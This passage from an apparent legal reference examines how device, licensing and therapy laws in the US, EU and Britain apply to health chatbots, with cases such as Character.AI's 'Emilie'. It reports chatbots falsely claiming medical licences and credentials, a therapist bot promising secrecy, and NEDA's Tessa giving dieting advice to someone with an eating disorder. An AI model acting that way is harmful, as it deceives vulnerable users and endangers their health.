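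In one of the guidance's invented examples, a scribe that only summarises consultations is not a device, but an identical scribe is one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". In another, a scribe is labelled as giving no clinical suggestions, but the user can ask for "insights" that include diagnoses. MHRA regards this scribe as a device despite an on-screen warning that the feature doesn't replace traditional diagnosis, because the maker built and promoted a feature with a medical purpose.

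MHRA also calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and expects makers to address foreseeable misuse through design first. But it says misuse and unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes", so an AI scribe that occasionally invents a diagnosis does not become a diagnostic device for that reason alone.

Great Britain puts most software of this kind in a lower risk class than the EU does. A device that allows "direct diagnosis" is generally class IIa in Great Britain and needs outside certification. If the users are lay people, an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct. Most other software is class I, whose makers can declare conformity themselves. Northern Ireland follows the EU Regulation, so a triage chatbot could be class IIb there but class IIa in Great Britain.

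Some people in the field hope that careful phrasing can keep a product unregulated. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which does not represent the agency's policy, describes a February 2026 meeting of experts from industry, medicine and regulation. They thought that "You have this disease" would make a chatbot look like a medical device, but that "You may have this disease" would not, because it leaves the decision to the user. This distinction is hard to reconcile with MHRA's view of indicative diagnoses for lay users. It also depends on the single word "may", and participants in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment rated an answer containing "probably" as sounding fairly confident.

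The workshop suggested that makers publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why their product is not a device and how they stop it from taking on medical functions. Unlike "not for diagnosis", this would give outsiders something to check, although MHRA would have no power to enforce it. The rules may change soon. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations for a new British framework in September, and the government has not yet responded.

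### Three chatbots under the three regimes

Suppose a company's website promotes a general-purpose chatbot for help with letters, homework and recipes, and a notice on the screen says "Not a medical device. Not for diagnosis or treatment." The company keeps the notice on the screen but runs an advertisement that says "Calf sore? Find out what your symptoms mean." Later it adds a feature that reads uploaded medical records and recommends what each user should do, still without removing the notice.

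| | General chatbot with a notice | The same chatbot, advertised for symptoms | Reads records and gives recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | FDA leaves it alone, though the law is arguable | Device, but FDA may choose not to enforce | Probably a device, unless it sticks to lifestyle advice |
| European Union | Not a device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device if the advice concerns illness, class IIa or higher |
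| Great Britain | Unlikely to be a device | Device, class IIa if it suggests a diagnosis | Probably a device, and the class depends on what it tells people |

In the United States, a general chatbot's design and everything the company says about it indicate a non-medical use. But the company knows that many people ask the chatbot about their health, which is some evidence that it intends a medical use. The exemptions don't apply, because the answers go beyond lifestyle advice and the readers are not professionals. So the company depends on the argument that it doesn't intend the medical use, and on the FDA's reluctance to pursue general chatbots. In the EU and Britain, the chatbot is not a device because the manufacturer's materials give it no medical purpose. The notice helps a little here because it is consistent with everything else.

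The advertised chatbot's code has not changed, but the advertisement is direct evidence of intended use in the US, the EU and Britain, and it contradicts the disclaimer. An American company would next look for an exemption. The wellness exemption does not cover interpreting a sore calf, and the decision-support exemption does not cover software for lay users. FDA's mobile app policy on symptom checklists might apply, in which case the chatbot would still be a device, but one that FDA chooses not to regulate. Europe has no comparable policy for this product. In the EU, Rule 11 would make the chatbot at least class IIa, and class IIb if it triages possible emergencies. In Britain, it would be class IIa if it tells users which conditions they may have. The company could withdraw the advertisement, but it would also have to correct the sales presentations, app store descriptions and customer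 stories that make the same claim.

Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both launched products in January 2026 that let users connect their medical records. What a chatbot is designed to do with such data is also evidence of its intended use. If it uses step counts to recommend a bedtime, an American company can argue that it is a wellness product. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, has a generative AI feature that analyses users' data and gives personalised wellness recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom said the feature needed no submission to FDA before launch. If the chatbot tells a user to take less of a medicine, the wellness argument fails, because FDA's wellness guidance excludes products whose outputs people are meant to use for treatment decisions.

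In the EU, the closest precedent is *Snitem*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2017 under the previous law. It concerned software that helped doctors to prescribe. The court held that a function that uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses can make the software a medical device, at least for that function. In OpenAI's story about Rich Kaplan, ChatGPT did much the same task for a patient when it checked his medication list for interactions.

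A chatbot that only explains test results is the hardest case to classify. The British workshop considered Numan, a company whose AI health coach, Nu, was to start explaining users' blood tests. Participants felt that Nu would come close to being a medical device once it used personal medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or claimed to. They noted that the existing rules don't make clear whether telling users they are anaemic, rather than low in iron, is a direct diagnosis. A company in this position should ask the regulator before launch, because an on-screen disclaimer won't settle whether its chatbot is a medical device.

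OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of ChatGPT Health when it opened early access in January 2026. Medical device law may have been one reason, but European privacy law would also explain the exclusion.

### Does knowing about medical use mean intending it?

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by student fellow Quincy Martin and Harvard law student Alex Peile, argues that FDA should already be regulating ChatGPT Health. They point out that FDA can look beyond OpenAI's statement that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, and consider the product's design and what OpenAI knows about how people use it. They argue that OpenAI knows people will ask about a lingering cough to avoid paying for a doctor, and that if it doesn't build the product to prevent this, the missing safeguard is a design choice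 and the intended use includes diagnosis.

The point about knowledge fits the text of the federal rule. The point about missing safeguards is weaker, since OpenAI does instruct its models, in its published rules, to avoid definitive medical advice, even if the models often fail to comply. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI made a newer model better at recognising urgent cases, which is a medical task, and promoted the improvement.

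But by this evidence, work that makes a chatbot safer for someone with a blood clot also makes it look more like a device, so a company could strengthen its legal position by leaving the chatbot bad at triage. FDA could avoid this by treating emergency warnings more leniently than reassurance, because a false warning usually just leads to an unnecessary visit. Martin and Peile also go too far in saying that FDA should be obligated to act, because FDA may decline to enforce device rules even where they apply, and it does so for many low-risk products.

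The opposing view is that a general tool doesn't become a medical device because of how people choose to use it. People have looked up symptoms in search engines for decades, with the companies' full knowledge, and FDA has not treated search engines as devices. *Is my software a medical device?*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device makers, cites ChatGPT Health as proof that "claims, not capability, draw the line". It says OpenAI has kept the product on the wellness side of that line by limiting its claims, and that the current political environment has probably helped.

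This argument is strong for ordinary ChatGPT, because healthcare accounts for only a small share of its messages and a company that makes a general-purpose tool can't avoid making one that people can also use for medical questions. The argument is much weaker for ChatGPT Health, where somebody who asks about a blood test is using the product as its name suggests. The workshop's participants warned makers about names for the same reason, and gave "Clinical Companion" as an example of a name to avoid for a non-clinical tool.

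The comparison with search engines also has limits, because a search engine finds pages written for everyone, whereas a chatbot writes an answer for one person. Bird & Bird's *AI as a medical device* draws a similar distinction under British law between a tool that analyses a user's inputs over time to advise on preventing specific conditions and one that filters general information.

In Europe, a company's knowledge of how people use its chatbot almost certainly isn't enough to make the chatbot a medical device. A regulator would have to rely on what the company says, and OpenAI has said quite a lot. If a regulator treated OpenAI's story about the stroke warning to Ayrin Santoso as promotional material, the story would count as an implied claim about triage, and under MHRA's guidance a disclaimer would not cancel that claim. In the United States, FDA could combine the story with the message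 counts and the product's design. This would make a much stronger case than the counts alone, although FDA has shown no sign of wanting to bring it.

FDA's restraint also affects companies that accept regulation. A regulated chatbot has to stay within the purpose its maker has tested, so it will refuse some questions. The workshop's participants expected users to take those questions to a general-purpose chatbot that answers them, and recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. Regulators can't easily use device law to impose this on a maker that claims no medical purpose. The change would also take answers away from people who have no doctor to ask, including some whom the regulated chatbot has refused.

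## Checking whether the chatbot is practising medicine without a licence

The FDA's reluctance to regulate general-purpose chatbots leaves room for states to act. In the United States, the federal government regulates medical products, while each state licenses doctors and acts against people who practise without a licence. Device law applies mainly on the basis of what the maker intends, whereas licensing law applies on the basis of what somebody does or tells the public they are entitled to do. Both laws can apply to the same chatbot, as the law professor Chris Robertson told Payne (2026), in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*.

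Some private plaintiffs now plead unlicensed practice, but a licensing board has an easier case to make. In Pennsylvania, a court can order unlicensed practice to stop without proof that it injured anyone, so a board can sue before anyone is hurt. By contrast, Scott Winters has to connect ChatGPT's answers to the clots in his lungs, and Bowen Wan's parents have to connect its answers to her death.

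### A psychiatrist called Emilie

Character.AI is a website and app where users create characters and chat with them. Its more than 20 million monthly users have made over 18 million characters. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical licensing board, the State Board of Medicine, asked a state court to stop the site's owner, Character Technologies, from practising medicine. The board's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes what a state investigator found after opening a free account and searching for "psychiatry".

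The investigator chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could assess if medication would help, Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." Emilie claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration in the UK. When he asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed a licence there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

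By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. Nobody has published how many people were involved, or how many of them believed Emilie was a real psychiatrist.

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone who is not a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, use a title that presents them as authorised to practise it, or present themselves as authorised in any other way. Giving the false licence number fits the last of these very well. The board wants the court to order the company to cease and desist. According to the law firm Dechert, the state is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

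### Whether "it's fiction" is a defence

Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment. A spokesperson told Law360 that every chat carries a prominent notice that the character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. In other notices, the company warns users not to rely on characters for professional advice. As Dechert summarises the argument, a user told that a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

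That would be a good defence against a user who sued for fraud, but a weaker one against the board, which doesn't have to prove that anybody relied on Emilie. The company could argue instead that a fictional doctor isn't presenting itself as a doctor, just as an actor who recites a licence number on stage isn't practising medicine. It could also point out that the investigator created a character of his own to talk to Emilie. But an actor doesn't ask audience members about their depression and offer to assess them for medication. Someone who came to the site feeling low could easily lose track of what was fictional, and a notice that never changes would do little to remind them.

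Cooley warns that disclaimers can even help the other side, because they may show that the company knew the law.

Randi Seigel, a lawyer interviewed by Payne, notes that a user created Emilie. This gives the company a better argument and raises the question of how closely a developer must police what people do with its product. The board argues that the company practises medicine by *allowing* such a character to talk to the public. The user presumably wrote the character's description, but the company's model produced the conversation, apparently including the licence number.

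The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and the company has since filed for bankruptcy, on 12 October 2026. Two days later, state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court what they would want from any buyer, including the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract for buyers included none of the states' nine conditions.

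A false professional title also matters for privacy, as one of the states' examples shows. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) quotes a character that posed as a therapist and promised a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." By then, the company was offering users' private conversations for sale or license.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform and its AI models with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), its chief executive describes the new owner as committed to the safety of users. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but states can still enforce their regulatory laws, so the board can probably continue. But an order against a company that no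 longer runs the site would achieve little unless the order also bound the buyer.

### Five more sites

In June 2026, White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*, repeated the investigator's approach with ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots for the news organisation Spotlight PA. He chose or created doctor characters, described invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Bots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

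This is a reporter's spot check, so it can't show how often these bots falsely claim to be licensed. It does suggest that developers can prevent this, since three of the most widely used chatbots did not make such claims.

When a reporter asked Replika's chatbot whether it was a doctor, it said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. He then told it that it was a doctor and asked for its licence number, and it gave him a false one. A deployer can also tell a general-purpose model that it is a doctor, by writing "You are Dr Jenna" in the system prompt. OpenAI's usage policy has forbidden customers to claim credentials for the AI since November 2026, but that rule applies to the customer, not the model. Anyone testing a chatbot should therefore ask for its licence number both before and after telling it that it is a doctor.

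### New laws on titles and therapy

Several states no longer rely on old licensing statutes alone. California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from using terms that falsely imply a health care licence. Oregon's law, in force since January 2026, protects only nursing titles. *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes it as barring "a nonhuman entity" from using them. Delaware's new law goes further and, according to Cooley, bars nonhuman entities from using titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse", from practising medicine, and from ever holding a licence to do so.

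Other states have banned AI therapy chatbots. In November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The Illinois law, signed in August 2025, says that nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services", including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them (DLA Piper, 2025). Fines reach $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. In Maine, offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*). Colorado requires a licensed professional to deliver psychotherapy. It also forbids companies to market a chatbot as equivalent to a licensed therapist, or to let it imply that health privacy law protects what users tell it (Becker's Behavioral Health,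 *6 states regulating AI in mental health*).

The seven laws may not all be bans on therapy. *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, a Hastings Center essay by Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and I. Glenn Cohen, describes Tennessee's law as a narrower rule about mental health titles. If that is right, a chatbot in Tennessee could do much of what a therapist does as long as it didn't claim to be one.

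Utah took a different approach in 2025. It allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them, according to Quartz (2026).

The effect of a disclaimer varies widely from one of these laws to another. Suppose one chatbot claims to be a licensed psychiatrist, under a notice that its characters are fictional. Another says "This sounds like depression" and leads the user through weeks of exercises, under a notice that it is not a therapist. Courts have hardly begun to apply these laws to chatbots, so the entries below are interpretations of the laws' wording.

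| State | False licence, with a notice that it is fiction | Treats depression, with a notice that it is not a therapist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pennsylvania | The issue in the Emilie case | Arguably practising medicine, whatever the notice says |
| California (AB 489) | Probably a violation | Probably not covered |
| Delaware | Probably a violation, since the title alone is enough | Arguably practising medicine |
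| Illinois | A violation if it offers therapy | A violation if the exercises count as therapy |
| Utah | Ordinary licensing law still applies | Allowed if the notice also says that it is software |

The second notice is true, which helps in California because it avoids implying that the chatbot is licensed. In Illinois, it is useful evidence that the company isn't offering therapy, but it doesn't change whether the service is therapy. Utah requires disclosure as a condition of operating.

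New York's Senate passed a bill, S7263A, in May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. Under the bill, a company could not "waive or disclaim liability" by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, Dechert reports. The state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

### Doing a doctor's work without the title

The Pennsylvania case is easy to understand because the chatbot, Emilie, gave a false licence number, but this also limits how much the case can decide. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen expect few similar cases, because companies already have strong reasons to stop their chatbots from claiming credentials. They point out that the board alleges no injury and doesn't argue that Emilie's answers were medically wrong. A ruling would give little guidance on the much more common conversations in which a chatbot claims no licence but provides something very like care.

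ChatGPT's alleged answers to Winters and Wan belong to that group. Apparently, neither thought they were talking to a licensed doctor. But ChatGPT allegedly told Winters that he had dysautonomia, and gave Wan a schedule for coming off an anti-seizure medicine. An unlicensed person who did this for paying strangers would risk prosecution, even if they began every consultation with "I am not a doctor".

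There is a good argument for treating a company the same way. Pennsylvania's list of forbidden conduct begins with practising medicine, and claiming to be authorised to do it is a separate item. The danger to someone with a sore calf comes from being told to stay at home, and a title only makes them more likely to listen. If states enforced only the rules on titles, a company could delete the word "doctor" and leave its chatbot's answers unchanged. Pennsylvania's aims also go beyond titles, since the state said when announcing its lawsuit that it wants to stop companion bots from posing as professionals "and providing medical advice".

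It is hard to decide when a conversation becomes medical practice. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen think this is especially hard in mental health, where talking is itself the treatment, so one exchange can be emotional support, diagnosis and therapy at once. With human practitioners, a court can look for an appointment, a fee or a clinic. But a chatbot is always available, usually for a flat subscription, and people use the same chat window for unrelated tasks such as homework.

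Companies can also respond to rules about wording by changing how they describe a chatbot, without necessarily changing what it tells users. Earkick, a mental health app whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist. When users called it one in their reviews, the company adopted the term so that the app would show up in searches. In September 2025 it dropped therapy and medical terms again. The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape of AI therapy apps* (2025) reports that Earkick's Karin Stephan finds much of the Illinois law "very muddy" and that the company had not limited access there.

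Free speech is the other main objection. A chatbot produces only words, and the First Amendment limits how far American governments can restrict what people say or read. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to decide at an early stage of a case that Character.AI's output counts as speech, but she accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled, so no court answered the question on full evidence (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*).

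In a more recent decision that favours the states, a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a New Jersey licence before consulting with patients there by telemedicine. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*, the court held that the rule fits a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and is not subject to the strictest First Amendment test. A state can therefore require a licence for a consultation even when it consists entirely of talk. But the case concerned doctors speaking to their own patients. A chatbot explaining blood clots in general terms looks more like an encyclopaedia entry, and a state that required a licence for that would probably lose in court.

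Tailored advice is easier for a state to regulate, but banning all of it would go too far. A neighbour who says "that could be a clot, go to hospital" isn't practising medicine, and the law should not make a company afraid to let its chatbot say the same. A board would have a much stronger case against a company whose chatbot repeatedly gives individual users doses or plans for stopping a prescribed medicine. Those answers can do serious harm, are easy to recognise in a transcript, and are clearly not general information. A board is unlikely to be able to police other tailored advice one conversation at a time.

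Cooley advises companies to separate educational information from anything resembling licensed clinical advice, and to enforce that boundary through the model and content moderation, not through disclaimers alone. The sample statement of purpose earlier in this reference rules out diagnosis and changes to medicines, so a chatbot that obeyed it would stay on the safer side of the boundary.

### Utah's openly medical chatbot

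Utah has also let a company offer AI openly as medical care. The state runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which it temporarily relaxes some of its laws, including those on practising medicine, so that a company can test a product on agreed terms. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure.

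Payne reports that the state's medical licensing board objected in April and demanded that the pilot stop immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new interactions, and make sure that the drug still works. It also complained that nobody had asked for its views. The state refused, saying that it had consulted doctors and that a doctor would oversee renewals in the first phase. Zach Boyd, who manages the pilot for the state, acknowledged that the sandbox does not change federal law, so the FDA's device rules could still apply.

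A state can start by having a doctor oversee every decision, then loosen that oversight in stages. Suppose a state let an AI issue new prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of creams, and set this schedule.

| Patients | What a physician does |
| --- | --- |
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

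If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (using the 3/n approximation applied above to missed emergencies). If they find none in the first 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that point it would be reasonable to relax the checks on acne creams, where a mistake usually means irritated skin, but far too early to relax them on blood thinners.

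Someone who asks Doctronic's chatbot to renew a prescription is openly seeking medical care, and the state has limited which drugs the AI may renew. ChatGPT can discuss any drug, but its users have no such protection when they ask about one. A state can supervise a system like Doctronic's closely only because the system's task is small. No state could list every permitted answer for a general-purpose chatbot, so its maker could join such a scheme only for one task at a time. The chatbot would still need firm limits on how it handles every other medical question.

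## Keeping a demonstration from becoming an advice service

Doctronic agreed terms with Utah before its chatbot renewed any prescriptions. Other chatbots end up doing medical work without anyone consulting a regulator. The public may mistake a prototype built to demonstrate the technology for a finished service, or an organisation may use it in place of staff. Another company may build its own product on the model, or the developer may extend a general product into health. The limits that made sense for the demonstration are often not carried over.

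### A prototype open to everyone

In April 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2024) announced S.A.R.A.H., a "digital health promoter prototype" that appeared on screen as a woman. It answered questions at any hour, in eight languages, about healthy habits and mental health, including how to quit smoking.

The limits on WHO's chatbot were sensible in principle. *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* (Nix, 2024) reports that WHO's website warned that answers "may not always be accurate". The chatbot had no diagnostic feature, and its makers had programmed it to avoid topics outside WHO's remit, including questions about specific drugs. It often referred people to their healthcare provider.

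Within about two weeks of the launch, a radiologist and journalists had found gaps. Asked whether American regulators had approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, S.A.R.A.H. replied that it was still in trials, although it had been approved 15 months earlier. The training data for the underlying model, GPT-3.5, ended in September 2021. If the rule about specific drugs had worked, S.A.R.A.H. would not have answered the question. Yet it gave no help when the radiologist asked where to get a mammogram in Washington, a harmless question that a health promoter should be able to handle.

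Nix reports no injured users, and there is no public record of what people did with the answers. On its page WHO's *S.A.R.A.H*, the organisation now calls the project a research prototype that is "not currently in active public deployment", but gives no date or reason. It is unclear how many people mistook S.A.R.A.H. for a finished service, but the mistake would have been easy to make because anyone could open it and it carried WHO's name.

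### A charity's chatbot that changed twice

Tessa began as a much more restricted system. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) paid researchers to build it to help prevent eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the version they tested could only choose from prewritten replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said this version "couldn't go off the rails".

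In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, installed an upgrade that allowed the chatbot to compose new replies. On 31 March 2023, NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers that the charity was closing its helpline after more than 20 years and would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, including Tessa. She later said that people had conflated two separate decisions. The researchers' tests had not covered the upgraded software or its use as a replacement for the helpline, which is how many people understood its role.

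Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, heard about the change and tried the chatbot in May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Many dieters get the same advice, but it can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots.

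The charity had received a warning seven months earlier, in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder organisation reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. The wording was soon removed. Michiel Rauws, who runs Cass, says it came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract, while Thompson says that NEDA was never told about it and would have refused. Whoever is right, removing the wording did not explain how it had got there, which would have been more useful to know.

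Gizmodo reports that about 2,500 people had used Tessa and that outsiders can't tell how many of them got harmful replies. A psychologist who tried the chatbot received similar weight-loss advice, so Maxwell's conversation was not an isolated case. Neither report describes a user who became ill because of the advice.

### Products built on somebody else's model

Anyone can publish a customised version of ChatGPT, with its own name and instructions, in OpenAI's GPT Store. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) found 6,233 medical ones in January 2026, including 690 published by a single creator. About 86% of the medical ones had fewer than 100 conversations, but 15 had more than 100,000.

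The researchers examined 1,500 of these chatbots, including the 1,000 most used. An AI model compared each one's name, description and suggested opening questions with OpenAI's usage policies and flagged 49.8% as likely violations. The share was 54.3% among the most used and 33.6% among the least used. A flag means only that the listing appeared to break the policies, though human reviewers agreed with the AI on about 90% of a sample. Ogundoyin and colleagues also found the policies vague about whether a disclaimer makes a difference. Still, a chatbot that advertises diagnosis is likely to attract people who want a diagnosis.

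Each chatbot also received a diagnostic exam question. Five refused to answer because they could not give medical advice, and they were scored zero for accuracy. A clinic choosing a chatbot from such a ranking would have found the most cautious ones at the bottom.

Hospitals have built on open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reports that at least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models by early March 2025, less than two months after that year's first release. Some Chinese medical researchers warned of "substantial clinical risk". *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Liu, 2025) found 58 deployments in 48 of China's top 100 hospitals. Most were for staff. Of the 58, 35 helped with diagnosis and only six were for educating patients. The hospitals disclosed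 an assessment before launch for 21 deployments, and never explained how they had done it. Some may have tested without announcing it, but the first hospital started using DeepSeek on 10 February, 18 days before the first study of its performance in health care came out.

Google's MedGemma, an open model trained on medical text and images, is also in live use. Google's *Elevating national guideline inquiries with MedGemma's multimodal reasoning* reports that over a thousand health professionals a month in Malaysia use it through AskCPG, an assistant for searching clinical guidelines. Taiwan's health insurance administration has used it to analyse more than 30,000 pathology reports, according to The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis*. AskCPG is much less risky than a symptom chatbot on a public website because its answers reach patients only through a professional.

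### The developer's own move into health

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT Health is the clearest example of a developer extending its own product. OpenAI controls the model, the system prompt, the notices and the monitoring, so it does not have to rely on another company to keep the limits on use in place. The danger is that it keeps describing the product as it did before the extension. "ChatGPT is not a doctor" was a fair description of a program that mostly helped with emails and homework, but it is much less informative about one that reads blood tests.

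### Which limits survive

A developer can state a limit on use in the licence or the model card, a document that describes what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. The developer can also put the limit in the system prompt or an on-screen notice, or train the model to follow it.

| Limit | Public takes a prototype for a service | Organisation uses it in place of staff | Another company builds on the model | Developer extends its own product |
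| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | In force, but users rarely read it | Binds the organisation | Binds the company, but often drops out of the paperwork | Developer can rewrite it |
| Model card | Online, but users rarely see it | Useful if the organisation asks for it | Engineers may read it, patients won't | Out of date until the developer revises it |
| System prompt | Survives | Survives until the supplier changes it | Usually lost | Developer rewrites it |
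| On-screen notice | Survives | Survives if the organisation keeps the original page | Lost | Often survives, even when it no longer fits |
| Trained behaviour | Survives | Survives until an update | Mostly survives, but further training can weaken it | Survives until retraining |

A company that downloads an open model gets the trained behaviour and the licence, but only the trained behaviour affects what a patient reads. A developer that wants its model to tell people with chest pain to go to hospital, whoever deploys it, has to train that behaviour in before release. The company deploying the model can still train it out or override it with a system prompt.

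### What the licences forbid

The OpenRAIL-M licence from BigScience (2022), a collaboration that built the open language model BLOOM, lets people use, change and share a model for almost any purpose, but not "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Anyone who passes the model on, or offers it through a website, must include this ban in their own terms and require their users to obey it.

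The ban is too broad. Read literally, it stops a hospital from using the model in a thoroughly tested and certified product, or to explain a cholesterol result in plain words. Some related licences are more sensible. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) compared seven licences and found a version of the clause that forbids medical advice only from systems without accreditation, with exceptions for internal research under independent oversight and for use supervised by a medical professional. This narrower clause targets untested advice to lay people, where the danger is greatest. Licences in the OpenRAIL family differ on this point, so a company has to read the one that came with its model.

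MedGemma's terms don't ban medical advice. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) require anyone who distributes the model to seek authorisation from health regulators "when applicable" and to pass on the use restrictions. They also forbid any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also bans unlicensed medical practice, misleading claims of expertise and automated decisions that affect people's well-being in areas such as healthcare.

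Google DeepMind warns that the model's outputs are "not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis" or treatment recommendations. Yet in its documentation for developers, Google lists patient interviewing and triage among the possible uses, and on another page it says that developers are free to pursue any use within the terms. The statements are consistent if the warning is about the model as downloaded and the list is about products that somebody has adapted and validated. A developer who read only the list could easily miss that distinction.

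Google appears to be stricter about Gemini, its general-purpose model. *Clarification Needed*, a post on Google's developer forum by someone building a search tool for family doctors, quotes terms that bar use "in the healthcare space, for medical advice". The tool would only organise guidelines and a doctor's own notes, and its builder was unsure whether the ban applied.

### Does anyone enforce them?

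Licensors have few ways to find out about violations. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) calls the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Software can scan a program to identify the model it uses, but it can't easily detect whether users are asking for recipes or drug doses. Universities and small companies may not have the staff to look for violations.

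Projects that reuse a model also often drop its terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, into more than 136,000 software projects. Where a model came with an AI-specific licence, only 0.4% of the projects kept a licence of that kind. Most used a permissive licence, which allows practically any use.

It is debatable how many of these projects broke the rules. By the researchers' own criteria, 35.5% of the links between a model and a project did, but two older sets of criteria give 1.1% and 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older ones overlook restrictions on use. That is a good point, but a project that only fetches a model from Hugging Face may not be distributing it, and its own code can lawfully have a different licence. Whether or not a project broke the rules, a clinic's programmer who finds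 a permissive licence at the top of it has no reason to suspect that the model inside comes with a ban on medical advice. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes a similar drift towards looser licences when people publish altered versions of a model.

BigScience and Google both reserve the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". They cannot remotely restrict a copy that runs on a clinic's own server, because they have no connection to it. They can demand that the clinic stop, and can sue, but the patient who got the bad advice is not a party to the licence. OpenAI has much more control over the GPT Store, because it hosts every chatbot there and can remove any of them. Even so, half of those tested appeared to break its rules.

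### How legal responsibility moves

A licence moves responsibility by contract, but European law can also move it without a contract. The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", roughly whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a "deployer" and has lighter duties.

A user of the system can become its provider. According to the European Commission's summary in *Article 25*, this happens when somebody rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 25* allows the companies to divide the duties differently by contract in the case of rebranding.

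For a demonstration, the change of purpose matters most, and a clinic can make that change by giving the web page a new heading. A chatbot for studying how people describe symptoms is probably not high-risk. It probably becomes high-risk if a clinic offers it to tell patients how soon they need care, either because it is then a medical device that needs outside certification or because the Act lists emergency patient triage as high-risk.

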